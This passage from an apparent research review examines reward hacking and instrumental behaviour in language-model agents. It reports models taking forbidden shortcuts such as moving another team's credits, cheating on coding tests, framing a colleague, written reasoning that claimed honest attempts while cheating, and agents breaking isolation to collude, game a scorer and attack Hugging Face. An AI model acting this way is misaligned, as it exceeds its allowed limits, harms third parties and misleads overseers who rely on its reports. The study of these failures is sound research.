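| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit it, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules permit it, but it does not help | 1 |
| Rules forbid it, official route blocked | 37 |

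The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 runs, so the 5.1% is not a rate of disobedience. The more interesting result is that use of the shortcut fell from 17 runs to 1 when it was still allowed but no longer useful. The models took it when it served the task, not whenever it was available, which is how a system behaves if it chooses actions by their effects. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference.

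In a matched pair of runs with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile it later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Where the researchers could confirm that a model took the shortcut to complete the task, it had usually tried the official route first. They found no sign of coherent planning against the user. In these runs, the models pursued the user's own task further than the user's rules allowed.

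These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement, because the ten models differ in many other ways. Yufei He and colleagues (2025) built an earlier benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to test whether reinforced language models are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class it as narrow. A convincing test would give copies of one base model different amounts of reinforcement and run them all on tasks like these. Without such a test, the claim that more reinforcement leads to more instrumental behaviour is plausible but poorly supported.

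### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, is easy to produce. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. It is harder to determine whether such a habit spreads beyond the tasks used in training.

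In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to code. Outsiders could not tell how much the result depended on Anthropic's private models and training methods. In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models.

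They used difficult programming problems and left several ways to make the tests pass without solving anything. In one version the instructions described these tricks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the instructions did not mention them, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that did. With the instructions, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. With the documents, the two Olmo models did and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers then gave the models six tests of wider misbehaviour:

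| Model and source of the tricks | Average over six tests | Highest single test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% |

Most of these averages come mainly from one test, about framing a colleague. Without it, the first Olmo 7B run's average drops from 12.8% to 2.4%. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour after the same training with the tricks disabled, and two of the four models misbehaved more after reading the documents, before any reinforcement. So the spread is real in some models but uneven, and reward is not its only cause.

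The pattern is hard to explain if reward simply installs a desire for points, because training never rewarded a model for blaming a colleague. The simulator account explains it better. In human writing, people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, so rewarding a model for cheating may shift it towards that sort of character and the other things such a character does. On this account, the model learned the wider misbehaviour from text, and the reward for cheating made it more likely to appear. Nobody has shown that this happened in these runs.

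Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for straying far from its original behaviour. In some runs with this penalty, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Written reasoning is the most convenient evidence of planning in language models, but ordinary training settings can make it misleading.

### Agents at work

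Deployed systems provide cruder evidence. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are varied, and a model can't have trained on each client's job, so these agents must be applying much of what they learned in training to new work. The rise doesn't show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning or the software around the model contributed. And because the client sets the goal in every project, the index doesn't test whether the models have goals of their own.

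An incident in July 2026 gives more evidence about goals. During a security evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work in isolation contacted one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated together. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. Their main goal seemed to be to understand how the scoring worked.

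Reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect agents to develop the goal of finding out how they are scored. A model trained on thousands of different tasks meets a different problem each time, but something always scores the result. A tendency to find out what the scorer accepts could therefore help on nearly all the tasks, even though skill at one may be useless for the next. That would make it the kind of goal that Ngo and colleagues expect to carry over to new settings. A more mundane explanation is that an agent assigned to do well in an evaluation has an obvious reason to study the scoring, whatever its training rewarded. Once some agents had begun, others could pick up the project from their messages.

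The investigators had to infer the agents' motive largely from what the agents wrote, and 7% of the transcripts they examined had been spoofed. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, which fits poorly with the idea that they all shared a single fixed drive. The agency also did not emerge in a tool, because OpenAI had built these systems to act and had set them a task that called for persistence and ingenuity. But OpenAI had not asked them to cooperate or to attack another company, and they did both in pursuit of a score.
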